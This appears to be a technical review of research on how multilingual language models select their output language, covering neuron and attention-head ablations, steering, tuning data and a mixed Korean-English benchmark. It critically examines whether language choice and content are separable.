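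An ablation that disrupts a model's output language but mostly spares its factual recall proves little by itself. Suppose a model answers in the user's language 95% of the time and gets 60% of facts right, and an ablation lowers these figures to 30% and 57%. The removed components may control output language, but answering in the user's language may also just be the more fragile ability, which almost any damage would hurt first. If ablating different components lowers factual accuracy to 20% but leaves the language figure at 93%, fragility can't explain both results. Researchers also have to score facts in whatever language the answer uses, or every wrong-language answer will count as a factual error too.

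None of the main ablation studies from 2024 to 2026 has produced both results. Some have nearly produced the first, and few researchers have attempted the second.

### Finding language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the method that most later studies use. They run Wikipedia text in one language at a time through a model and count how often each feed-forward neuron is active, meaning that its value is above zero. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active. Dividing each $p_k$ by the sum over all languages gives shares $p'_k$ that add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of these shares, or LAPE (language activation probability entropy):

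$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The score is low when a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Active in Chinese | Active in Japanese | Active in English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.69 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.10 |

For neuron A the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and assign each to every language in which it is active on more than a set share of tokens (51.5% in Llama 2 70B). Neuron A would be a Chinese neuron. Neuron B would belong to both Chinese and Japanese, because a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific if its entropy is low, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*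 (2025) points out.

The score also depends on which languages are compared, a weakness that Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Without Japanese in the table, neuron B would have an entropy of 0 and appear specific to Chinese.

In Llama 2 70B, the method picked out about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. English had only 836, while the six other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model needs fewer English-specific neurons because English dominates its training data.

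The positions of these neurons complicate the search for an output control. About 7,000 were in the second of the model's 80 layers, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Those in the second layer probably help the model read its input, which is also how Tang and colleagues interpret them. In newer models such as Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found few language-specific neurons in the early layers and most in the later ones. The method finds neurons that are active while a model processes Chinese text, so it picks up neurons that help the model read Chinese or spell Chinese words along with any that make it choose Chinese.

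### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons of one language at a time to zero, and perplexity rose mainly in that language. They also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in each language, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the scores.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
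| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing random neurons did little, so the damage comes from these particular neurons. Removing one language's neurons can also damage another language. Removing the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as removing the French ones. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, probably because the two languages share characters. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. When Tang and colleagues removed more and more French neurons, up to 10% of all neurons, Spanish was noticeably affected and the other languages much less.

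The GPT-4 score combines language and quality, so a good English answer to a Chinese question and a bad Chinese answer could both score low. In one example, the researchers asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe its feelings as a climber on the summit of Everest. With its Simplified Chinese neurons off, the model answered in Traditional Chinese, inserted a whole English sentence, and wrote part of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. It still said it had reached the top and felt excited.

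The model preserved the content but not the language, as the account predicts. However, the Latin letters inside a Chinese name look like a wording error, as if the model had lost some of the characters it needed. Removing a control over output language should leave the model writing fluently in some other language, whereas this model seems to have lost part of its Chinese.

Gurgurov and colleagues provide a better example of a fluent switch. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons of one major language after another. With the English neurons off, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off too, most came out in Russian. Once Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were also off, the answers shifted to Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and later to Thai and Vietnamese. Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted throughout.

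This order of fallback languages suggests that the ablation affects the model's choice among languages. The researchers didn't report whether a Russian answer to an English question was correct, and they call the quality and fluency of such answers an open question. Their study therefore doesn't test the first half of the double dissociation.

Ablation can also improve the choice of language. When Nie and colleagues zeroed 100 neurons in the late layers of Llama 3 8B, the model went back to the user's language. They had selected neurons that promoted the wrong word, whereas LAPE selects neurons that are active in one language.

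### Task scores after ablation

Mondal and colleagues tested whether a model can still perform a task in a language without that language's neurons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. On XNLI, where the model only has to label how two sentences relate, zeroing a language's neurons lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu.

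XQuAD is different because the model has to copy the answer to a question from a passage. The table gives F1 scores. The researchers selected the neurons either by entropy or by a percentile rule, which ranks neurons by how often their value is unusually high.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama 3.1: Vietnamese | Llama 3.1: Hindi | Llama 3.1: Chinese | Mistral Nemo: Vietnamese | Mistral Nemo: Hindi | Mistral Nemo: Chinese |
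|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 64.1 | 77.5 | 74.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| Selected by entropy | 69.2 | 49.9 | 63.2 | 45.0 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| Selected by percentile | 73.8 | 62.9 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 63.8 | 76.2 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero does not significantly degrade performance. That fits the results on XNLI and for the percentile neurons, but zeroing the entropy neurons lowers XQuAD scores by 4 to 30 points. The percentile and entropy methods select largely different neurons, so a result about "the Chinese neurons" may hold only for the method used to identify them.

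The contrast between the tasks may be more important. The models did badly when they had to write Hindi, but nearly as well as before when they had to understand Hindi and print a label. This is what we would expect if the ablation damaged output and spared comprehension. The result would fit the account's prediction even better if the models had found the right answers and written them in English. An F1 score can't show this, because a model that could no longer find the answer in the passage would also lose points.

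### When zero does not mean off

Setting a neuron to zero may not switch it off, because the neurons in these models can have slightly negative values, which may also carry information. Mondal and colleagues therefore also held each neuron at the 10th percentile of its usual values. Zeroing the percentile neurons had little effect, but holding them at this level cut Mistral Nemo's XQuAD score to 6.5 in Vietnamese, 11.9 in Hindi and 17.0 in Chinese. Either zeroing had left these neurons close to their normal values, or holding a neuron near its minimum for every token is itself disruptive.

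In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) gave small models incomplete statements of fact, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probability of the answer in the statement's own language with its probability in a second language. Their score is the percentage of facts for which changing the second language's neurons made the answer in that language more likely relative to the answer in the first.

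With Indonesian sentences, switching off the English neurons should make English answers less likely and give a score near zero. But setting these neurons to zero gave a score of 100% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 84% and 99% in two other small models, from the Qwen2.5 and SeaLLMs families. Setting them to the 10th percentile gave 10%, 34% and 5%, as one would expect from neurons that are off.

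Many English neurons probably have negative values while these models read Indonesian, so setting them to zero raises their values. Ablating neurons this way may therefore sometimes weakly activate a language. This probably matters less when researchers zero the neurons of the language the model is processing, since those neurons are then usually well above zero.

### Switching the neurons on

If language neurons only control the output language, forcing them on should change the language and nothing else. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) tried this in an early experiment in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons whose activity best identified text in that language and the 1,000 whose activity was most consistently low on that text. They held all 2,000 at their usual values for that language while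 prompting the model to translate from English into "a target language", without naming one.

In Llama 2 7B, the share of translations in the chosen language rose from 0–4% to 58–77% for five languages. BLEU rose too, for example from 2.6 to 17.7 in German. The intervention on the neurons took the place of the missing instruction, and the model translated accordingly. In a small version of the multilingual model BLOOM, German output rose from 0% to 56%, but BLEU stayed at 1.3 because the German text had little to do with the English sentence. This model may have been unable to translate in the first place, so that the intervention changed only its output language.

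In the same study, when the prompt did name German, Llama 2 already answered in German 96% of the time. Forcing the German neurons on raised this to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. With Japanese, BLEU fell from 24.3 to 19.7. The translations got worse even though they were in the right language, so these neurons affect more than the choice of language, at least when researchers fix them at one value for every token.

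The number of neurons matters too. In XGLM, another multilingual model, Kojima and colleagues made the chosen language more likely by forcing more neurons at each end of the ranking, up to a limit somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 per end. Beyond that, the text degraded badly. Intervening on too many neurons can therefore damage language and content together, even if separate mechanisms normally handle them.

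To correct wrong-language answers, Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the intended language to their average activity for that language. The share of Llama 2 70B's answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian questions and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese ones. The quality scores changed by half a point or less in all six languages and fell only in Vietnamese. Marchisio and colleagues found much less language confusion in the base version of this model, so the prompt format probably matters a good deal. In another example, Tang and colleagues switched the Spanish neurons off and the Chinese ones on, and the model answered a Spanish question about time management with sensible advice in Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

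Gurgurov and colleagues measured how much it helps to remove one language's neurons while activating another's. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to force answers in each of the other languages. Adding the average activity of the target language's neurons produced the target language 43% of the time. Also zeroing the neurons of the question's language raised that to 55%, so the question's language apparently competes with the target. However, the questions were so simple that the test could hardly detect damage to the content of the answers.

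Harder tasks show more side effects. Rahmanisa and colleagues held language neurons at the maximum of their usual activity in six models and tested reasoning and knowledge. On XWinograd, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to, amplifying the neurons of the test language changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points on average, depending on the model. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points. The pattern was the same on a second reasoning test, but there was hardly any effect on a knowledge test.

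A control that changed only the output language shouldn't affect how well a model resolves a pronoun in a Portuguese sentence. The loss in accuracy could still come from the output side, since a strong push towards Japanese may disturb the comparison between two Portuguese answers even if the model has understood the sentence. Gurgurov and colleagues, who added average activity instead of replacing values with a maximum, mostly found neutral effects or modest gains, particularly between related languages. So some of the harm in the other study probably came from the strength of the push.

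### Attention heads

Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time, so the language of the user's question can reach the answer only through attention heads. A control that follows the user's language must therefore depend on some of those heads.

*Focusing on Language* (2025) scores attention heads by their importance for each language. For each language, the researchers switched off the 2% of heads with the highest scores, except those that mattered for all languages. This raised perplexity in that language more than switching off random heads did. As with the Portuguese features that Wong and colleagues removed, the increase doesn't show whether the model lost its preference for the language or its knowledge of it.

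*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for heads with more specific functions. It finds that some retrieval heads, which fetch facts from a long text, work across languages and others only in one, in proportions that differ between model families. It also defines "retrieval-transition heads". When a model answers in German about an English passage, these heads attend from the German words of the answer to the matching English words in the passage. Such heads could help turn content shared across languages into a particular language. They more likely help with wording than with choosing the language, because they are useful only once the model is writing German.

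Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Aya 23 8B, one at a time, and tested the model on 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. Another language model judged whether the content of each answer matched the correct one. Some heads affected only the English score, some only the Hindi score, some both and some neither.

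The judge scored only meaning, so an answer in the wrong language could still count as right. Most other studies lack such a separate content score, but Naufil doesn't report a matching score for language. With 500 questions, one percentage point is five answers, so some of the heads may look specific to a language only by chance. He also tested only the last layers, to finish the project early.

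In one of his examples, a passage on uranium explained that insoluble compounds are more dangerous than soluble ones. The full model answered correctly, but with any one of eight heads turned off, it answered "soluble uranium compounds". The answer became wrong but stayed in English, which is a small example of the second half of a double dissociation. This is only one question, and the model must have been close to the wrong answer if turning off any one of eight heads could produce it.

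### Removing language from the middle layers during reasoning

The best evidence for the first half comes from a study of reasoning. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, start from the idea that models reason in a form that depends little on language, so that language-specific signals in the middle layers may get in the way. They average a model's states at the last token of questions in each of 11 languages and find the set of directions along which the averages differ. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $M_s$, the ablation is

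$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M_s^{\top} M_s\, h.$$

This method applies Srivastav's ablation to several language directions at once. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the whole language part from the state, and a negative $\lambda$ strengthens it. The researchers remove the language part in the middle layers and put it back in the higher ones, so that the model can still write in the user's language.

The table gives accuracy on grade-school maths problems, averaged over the 11 languages, and the percentage of outputs in the language of the question. It shows four of the ten models. The last three are reasoning models.

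| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same language before | Same language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.8 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | 44.7 | 48.2 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 85.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 56.4 | 60.5 |

Accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points in maths and by up to 5.9 points on XWinograd. These gains are small, and the measurements aren't very stable. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on Russian problems after the ablation is 73.6% in two of the paper's tables, but its accuracy before the ablation is 60.8% in one and 71.2% in the other. The gain is therefore either 12.8 or 2.4 points. The main comparison is also with the unedited model rather than one with the same number of random directions removed. Still, the small gains are consistent, which is evidence that the models can solve the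 problems without the removed directions in their middle layers.

The edit hardly changed the language of the answer, but this result is less informative for some models than for others. Qwen3 8B answered in the language of the question only 27% of the time even before the edit, so the edit had little room to lower that rate. The model would score 27% if it always matched the question's language for three of the 11 languages and never for the rest.

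The result most relevant to the separate-control account comes from stronger ablation. As Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language part from Qwen2.5 7B, its answers to questions in French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili moved increasingly into English. Maths accuracy rose as they removed more, both in this model and in the two others they examined more closely. At least for maths problems, the output language was disrupted while the content survived, which is the first half of a double dissociation.

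Part of the rise in accuracy probably comes from the switch to English, since models often reason better in it. That doesn't weaken the result much, because the model must still have understood a Thai problem to solve it in English. A bigger worry is that ablation more easily stopped the model from answering in languages with little training text, so the same ablation can look selective for Swahili just because the model's Swahili is fragile.

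Two other findings show the limits of the separation. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the language component, accuracy fell, steeply in QwQ 32B, so the language signal does affect reasoning. They describe this as evidence of entanglement, which their method then reduces. When they removed the language component in the upper layers, the output became incoherent, and they conclude that these layers need it to write fluently. The removal would be better evidence for a separate control if it had changed only the output language. In the upper layers, choosing a language and writing it well seem to depend on the same signals.

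### Removing what the languages share

The second half requires removing the shared part and checking whether the output language stays the same. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) come nearest to this in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, although they were studying the brain. They trained six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families further on English, Chinese and French, then estimated how much each parameter mattered for each language. Parameters that mattered for all three formed a shared core, and those that mattered mainly for one formed a language-specific set. They then set the top 1% of one of these sets to zero, which they call a lesion.

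Cui and colleagues mainly measured how well a model's states predict brain activity. They used an existing dataset in which 112 native speakers of the three languages listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in a brain scanner. They fitted a linear model to predict the activity at each point of the brain from the language model's last layer. The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60%. Language-specific lesions had much smaller effects, which were largest when the lesion matched the listener's language. The English and French lesions affected English and French listeners more than Chinese listeners.

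From these results, Cui and colleagues propose that languages share a backbone with specialised parts embedded in it. If languages shared everything, a French lesion should hurt predictions for all listeners equally. If each language had its own module, removing a small shared core should do less damage, and English and French lesions shouldn't overlap. The proposal agrees with the separate-control account on shared processing, but the specialised parts could hold French grammar, for example, without controlling anything.

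The core lesion also did too much damage to serve as a test of content alone. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the roughly 150,000 (the size of the vocabulary) expected from a model that guessed evenly among all its tokens. It also merged the last-layer states for the three languages, which normally form separate groups, so the model lost the distinction between languages as well.

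Random lesions of the same size did much less harm, so the core parameters are special in some way. But this doesn't show that they carry content, since removing parameters that every ability needs would also do more harm than a random lesion. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the general damage as a confound and suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that harm next-word prediction equally. Both remedies would also help in the neuron studies, where the size of the ablation often differs between languages. Neither would replace a direct measure of output language, which this study doesn't include.

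Copying internal states has come closer to showing a double dissociation between language and concept than removing components has. In Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues changed only the output language or only the concept, depending on which state they copied. They showed this only for single words, in prompts whose examples already made the output language clear.

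## Is the control over output language weakly trained, or trained towards the wrong language?

Patching and ablation show which internal states a model's output language depends on, but not how training got those states wrong. If a tuned model answers a Korean question in English, there are at least three possible explanations. The control over output language may never have been well trained. Tuning may have overwritten a control that worked in the base model. Or the control may still work, in that the model can write in any language it selects, but training has taught it a poor rule for selecting one.

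| Reading | How the errors should look | What should prevent or repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Weak control | Unreliable in many languages, even when the user names the language | Practice, meaning more examples with the right output language |
| Overwritten control | Absent from the base model and present after tuning | Gentler tuning, or freezing part of the model, without any multilingual data |
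| Wrong rule | Leaning consistently towards one language, and gone when the user names the language | Examples that contradict the rule |

A few hundred well-chosen examples should help under every reading, so a cheap repair settles little by itself.

### How much multilingual data a repair takes

Marchisio and colleagues almost removed monolingual confusion in Command R with instruction data that was 90% English. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, needed even less non-English data. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 English conversations, then added Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French one at a time, each replacing another 200 of the English conversations. GPT-3.5 rated each model's answers to 300 open-ended prompts per language for helpfulness, from 1 to 6. An answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

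For languages with a reasonable amount of text in Llama 2's pretraining data, the ratings rose sharply with the 200 Spanish conversations and stopped rising after the Russian ones. Languages outside the tuning data gained about as much as those in it. In Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, Spanish alone was usually enough.

The number of languages mattered more than the number of examples. When the researchers kept the number of non-English conversations at 400 but split them among more languages, the ratings rose with each added language. Adding more Spanish conversations helped less. If the control were only weakly trained, more Spanish examples should have helped about as much. The result makes more sense if the examples show the model which rule to follow. English and Spanish conversations alone also fit the rule "answer in English unless the prompt is in Spanish", but each further language makes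 "answer in the language of the prompt" the simpler explanation. Kew and colleagues similarly suggest that the tuning teaches "a simple mapping between input and output language".

Multilingual tuning made almost no difference on two multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write in the user's language. The tuning seems to have corrected the language of the answers without changing comprehension.

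Tuning could not supply what pretraining had left out. When Kew and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on a broader set of conversations in more than 30 languages, the model answered Icelandic prompts in Icelandic almost every time, but the answers were mostly nonsense. This is the reverse of the English article on rowing, because the language is right but the content is missing.

The new rule was also crude. In one task the model had to simplify a sentence without being told which language to use. If both the instruction and the sentence were in German, the model did well after multilingual tuning. If the instruction was in English and only the sentence was in German, its scores improved but stayed lower, partly because some answers were in the wrong language. A model can easily learn from such data to match the language of a prompt, but learning which part of a mixed prompt should decide the language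 is harder.

An even smaller number comes from Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 4,640 examples and found that putting only 40 of them into other languages clearly improved the answers, even in languages that were not among the 40. But PaLM 2 had almost no language confusion to begin with. The researchers sampled 240 answers from models tuned only in a language other than the prompt's, and all but one were in the prompt's language. The 40 examples must have improved something other than the choice of language, such as how well the model followed the request.

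The 239 correct answers are the more useful finding here, because each of these models had seen only one language in tuning, for up to about 55 passes over the same data by the paper's settings, and none of them learned to answer everything in that language. Shaham and colleagues attribute this to PaLM 2's pretraining, which covered hundreds of languages, whereas Llama's was mostly English. On that view, control over output language survives tuning in a single language if pretraining has trained it well, and Llama fails because its control was weak to begin with. That can't be the full explanation, because English-only tuning also badly hurt Command R in Arabic, which its base model had handled well.

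### English-only tuning that keeps the user's language

If tuning overwrites a working control, milder tuning should do less harm, even when all the data is English. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tested this in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, using Llama 2 and TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 7B with continued pretraining in ten languages. Native or fluent speakers scored answers from 0 to 2, with 30 prompts in each of English, French, Portuguese and Russian. The table shows averages over French, Portuguese and Russian.

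| Model | Tuning data | Right language | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 English examples | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 English examples | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 English examples plus translations | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| TowerBase 7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.89 | 1.31 |
| TowerBase 7B | 15,000 English examples plus translations | 1.92 | 1.26 |

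If every answer scored either 0 or 2 for language, a score of 1.87 would mean that about 93% were in the right language, and 1.27 that about 63% were. Llama 2 therefore mostly kept the user's language after tuning on English alone. Kew and colleagues' conclusion that a second language was necessary now looks too strong, though they used about a fifth as much data.

The smaller English set caused the damage, although under the wrong-rule reading the larger set, with fifteen times as many examples, should have taught "answer in English" more firmly. Chirkova and Nikoulina call this severe overfitting to English. Size may not be the only cause, since the smaller set also consists of carefully selected examples and produced much longer answers.

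The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also mattered. At a rate of 0.00001, every version except the one with 1,000 examples did well in all the languages. At 0.0001, the models switched language more often and misspelled more words. At 0.000001, they had not learned to answer properly. A developer could thus cause or avoid much of the confusion by changing only the learning rate, as we would expect if tuning overwrites something the base model already had.

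But these three languages are easy cases. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Meta's tuned Llama 2 70B mostly kept to Russian but never to Korean. The weak-control reading may fit Korean better, since Llama 2 was pretrained on little Korean.

Llama 2 also often failed to answer in the language the user named. When told in English to answer in French, Portuguese or German, the 13-billion-parameter model did so 47% of the time, compared with 79% when the instruction was in Russian. If the control worked and the model only chose badly when no language was named, it should have followed both instructions. The gap suggests that English prompts bias the model towards answering in English, strongly enough to override an explicit instruction about half the time.

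The last column of the table shows that fixing the output language does not make the answers accurate. Adding translations raised the language score of both models but lowered their factual accuracy, and no version came close to the score of about 1.8 that these models reached in English. Llama could answer in good Russian and still get the facts wrong. For example, it explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in other languages. Either the facts did not fully carry over from English, or the model lost them when producing Russian.

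### Penalising the wrong language

Supervised tuning rewards the right answer and never shows the model a wrong one. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that this missing penalty causes language confusion. They used ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a form of preference tuning that adds a penalty to the ordinary supervised loss. With $p_w$ for the probability of a preferred answer and $p_l$ for that of a rejected one, both averaged over tokens, the loss is

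$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} - \beta \log \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}.$$

If the Korean answer has a probability of 0.6 and the English one 0.3, then $r$ is 3.5 and the penalty is 0.25 before weighting by $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1. If the two are equally likely, the penalty rises to 0.69.

They tuned two small chat models on about 10,000 Korean instructions, each with a Korean answer to prefer and the same answer in English to reject. They then sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of sentences that were at least 90% Korean. The paper calls this LPR, but it is a different measure from the Language Confusion Benchmark's LPR.

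| Temperature | SmolLM2 1.7B, before | SmolLM2 1.7B, after | OLMo 2 7B, before | OLMo 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 95 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 84 | 100 | 30 | 99 |

Before tuning, OLMo 2 already preferred Korean at ordinary temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, where unlikely tokens are sampled much more often, it wrote consistently in Korean only after tuning. The tuning apparently widened the gap in probability between Korean tokens and others, as one would expect if it strengthened a weak control. Accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice exam did not noticeably change.

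The penalty on rejected answers seems to have mattered little. Supervised tuning without rejected answers did almost as well as ORPO, while DPO did much worse than both. After ORPO, the models gave mixed-language text the lowest probability relative to clean Korean, but this hardly showed in what they wrote.

Lee and colleagues also argue that pretraining did not discourage language mixing in SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, because the models' loss fell on both Korean and mixed-language answers as training progressed. But a model that is improving at both Korean and English should have lower loss on text in either language or a mix of the two. The size of the gap in loss between Korean and mixed-language answers would be more informative than the fact that both losses fell.

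Another problem is that the reported tests are in Korean, so a model that now answered every prompt in Korean would score as well as one that had learned to answer in the user's language. The result shows that 10,000 examples can firmly set the output language, but not whether they strengthened the model's control over it or made Korean the new default.

### A protected module for each language

*mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023) more directly tests the idea that tuning overwrites the control over output language, because its designers gave each language its own part of the model and left those parts unchanged during tuning. They started from the design of Google's multilingual model mT5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They then added a small module for each of 100 languages to every layer. The larger version has 580 million shared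 parameters and 14 million per language. A language label supplied from outside the model determines which module the text passes through.

The researchers then tuned the model on a task in one or a few languages, such as English summarization, and updated only the shared parameters. To get a summary in Swahili, they switched in the Swahili module. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size in which all languages share the extra modules. When the target language was not in the tuning data, mmT5 wrote the summary in the right language 99% of the time, compared with 7% for the fully shared model.

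Freezing the modules alone did not achieve that. In the first experiments, mmT5 also wrote in the wrong language, because tuning moved the shared parameters away from the state in which they had learned to work with the modules. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this representation drift. They solved the problem by also freezing parts of the shared decoder, especially its feed-forward neurons. Freezing the same parts of the fully shared model did not help.

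In mmT5's early failures, the label specified the correct language but the shared parameters overrode it, so a poor rule for choosing the language cannot explain them. This fits Li and Murray's idea that fine-tuning erases a distinction between languages that the model needs when generating text. The failures also count against a fully separate control, because protecting only the language-specific part was not enough.

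The drift affected more than the output language. After English-only tuning, the frozen version scored 76.3 in F1 across languages on the question-answering test XQuAD, compared with 66.9 for the version without the extra freezing. In English, the two were only about a point apart. When tuning covered all the languages, freezing made little difference to summaries. Tuning on one language therefore seems to cause the drift, and multilingual data and frozen parameters are two ways to prevent it.

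Even in the right language, mmT5's summaries were poor. After tuning on English alone, it scored 19.6 on ROUGE-1 in the other languages, against 16.2 for the fully shared model. Tuning on four languages raised mmT5 to 34.5 and the shared model to 18.6, and tuning on all the languages raised mmT5 to 41.6. Most of the gap between 19.6 and 41.6 must come from something other than the choice of language.

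### Prompts that mix two languages

*OLA*, published in January 2026, studies prompts that mix Korean and English. It found 335 conversations with such prompts in a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and the user specified the language of the answer in only 45 of them.

The benchmark has two settings. In the Simple setting, the grammar of the sentence comes from one language and some of the nouns from the other. For example, someone asks in English why one should do a warm-up set before the main exercise, but writes "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. The expected answer is in the language that supplies the grammar. In the Complex setting, the instruction is in one language and the text it applies to is in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for an explanation of an English passage wants the explanation in Korean, while someone who asks in English for a continuation of a Korean story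 wants the continuation in Korean.

Six native speakers, three of each language, judged which language they would expect the answer in. The researchers kept prompts on which at least two agreed, which left 537 Simple prompts and 1,110 Complex ones. For more than 90% of them, the judges said an answer in the other language would bother them at least enough to name the language next time. A response passes if most of its sentences are in the expected language, so a stray technical term doesn't count against it.

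The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, LG's EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1. Pass rates ranged from 60.9% to 85.8% in the Simple setting and from 57.9% to 68.0% in the Complex one. With an explicit instruction such as "Respond in Korean", all five models came close to 100%. They could evidently write both languages and obey a direct request, so their errors were in inferring which language to use.

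The errors are strongly skewed in one direction. The table gives pass rates in the Simple setting. It includes smaller sets, without human judgments, that mix English with Chinese and Indonesian.

| Model | Korean mix: English expected | Korean mix: Korean expected | Chinese mix: English expected | Chinese mix: Chinese expected | Indonesian mix: English expected | Indonesian mix: Indonesian expected |
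|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 100.0 | 36.5 | 99.3 | 41.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 | 100.0 | 8.8 | 99.3 | 16.9 | 97.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7 | 97.3 | 79.4 | 98.5 | 44.4 | 97.9 |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 68.0 | 88.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3 | 99.0 | 32.5 | 97.4 | 31.5 | 93.8 |

Llama 3 answered Korean questions in English, but these models answer English questions in Korean if a few of the nouns are Korean. The two commercial models do worst on the Korean mix when English is expected. If the control were only weak, the models should fail in both directions, or at least fall back on the language with the most training text. Instead, they almost always fall back on the language other than English. The researchers suspect that prompts that mix languages in the training data mostly come with answers in the language other than English.

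In most of these failures, the model writes in the wrong language from the first word and almost never switches to the right one, so they are errors in selecting the output language.

### What the models go by

The models' choice of output language seems to follow surface features of the prompt. In the English sentences with Korean nouns, the models answered in Korean more often as the share of Korean letters increased. They were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence. The language of the first word had no comparable effect.

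These are correlations across prompts, and the last word of the prompt can't fully explain the failures. In the Complex setting, each instruction appears once before its text and once after it. When English was the expected language, many prompts failed in both orders.

To test whether the models fail at choosing a language or at answering in the language they chose, the researchers asked them to name the language they should use, give a short reason, and then answer. On average, more than 92% of the answers were in the language the model had just named. The average was about 96% for English sentences with Korean nouns and 89% for Korean sentences with English nouns, where one model reached only 58.7%. In the Simple setting, most models chose the right language less often with this step than without it.

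The 92% is less independent of the other evidence than it looks. Once a model has written "I should answer in Korean", that text works much like an instruction from the user, and all five models follow such instructions. The 92% is weak evidence of what determines the output language when a model writes no such sentence.

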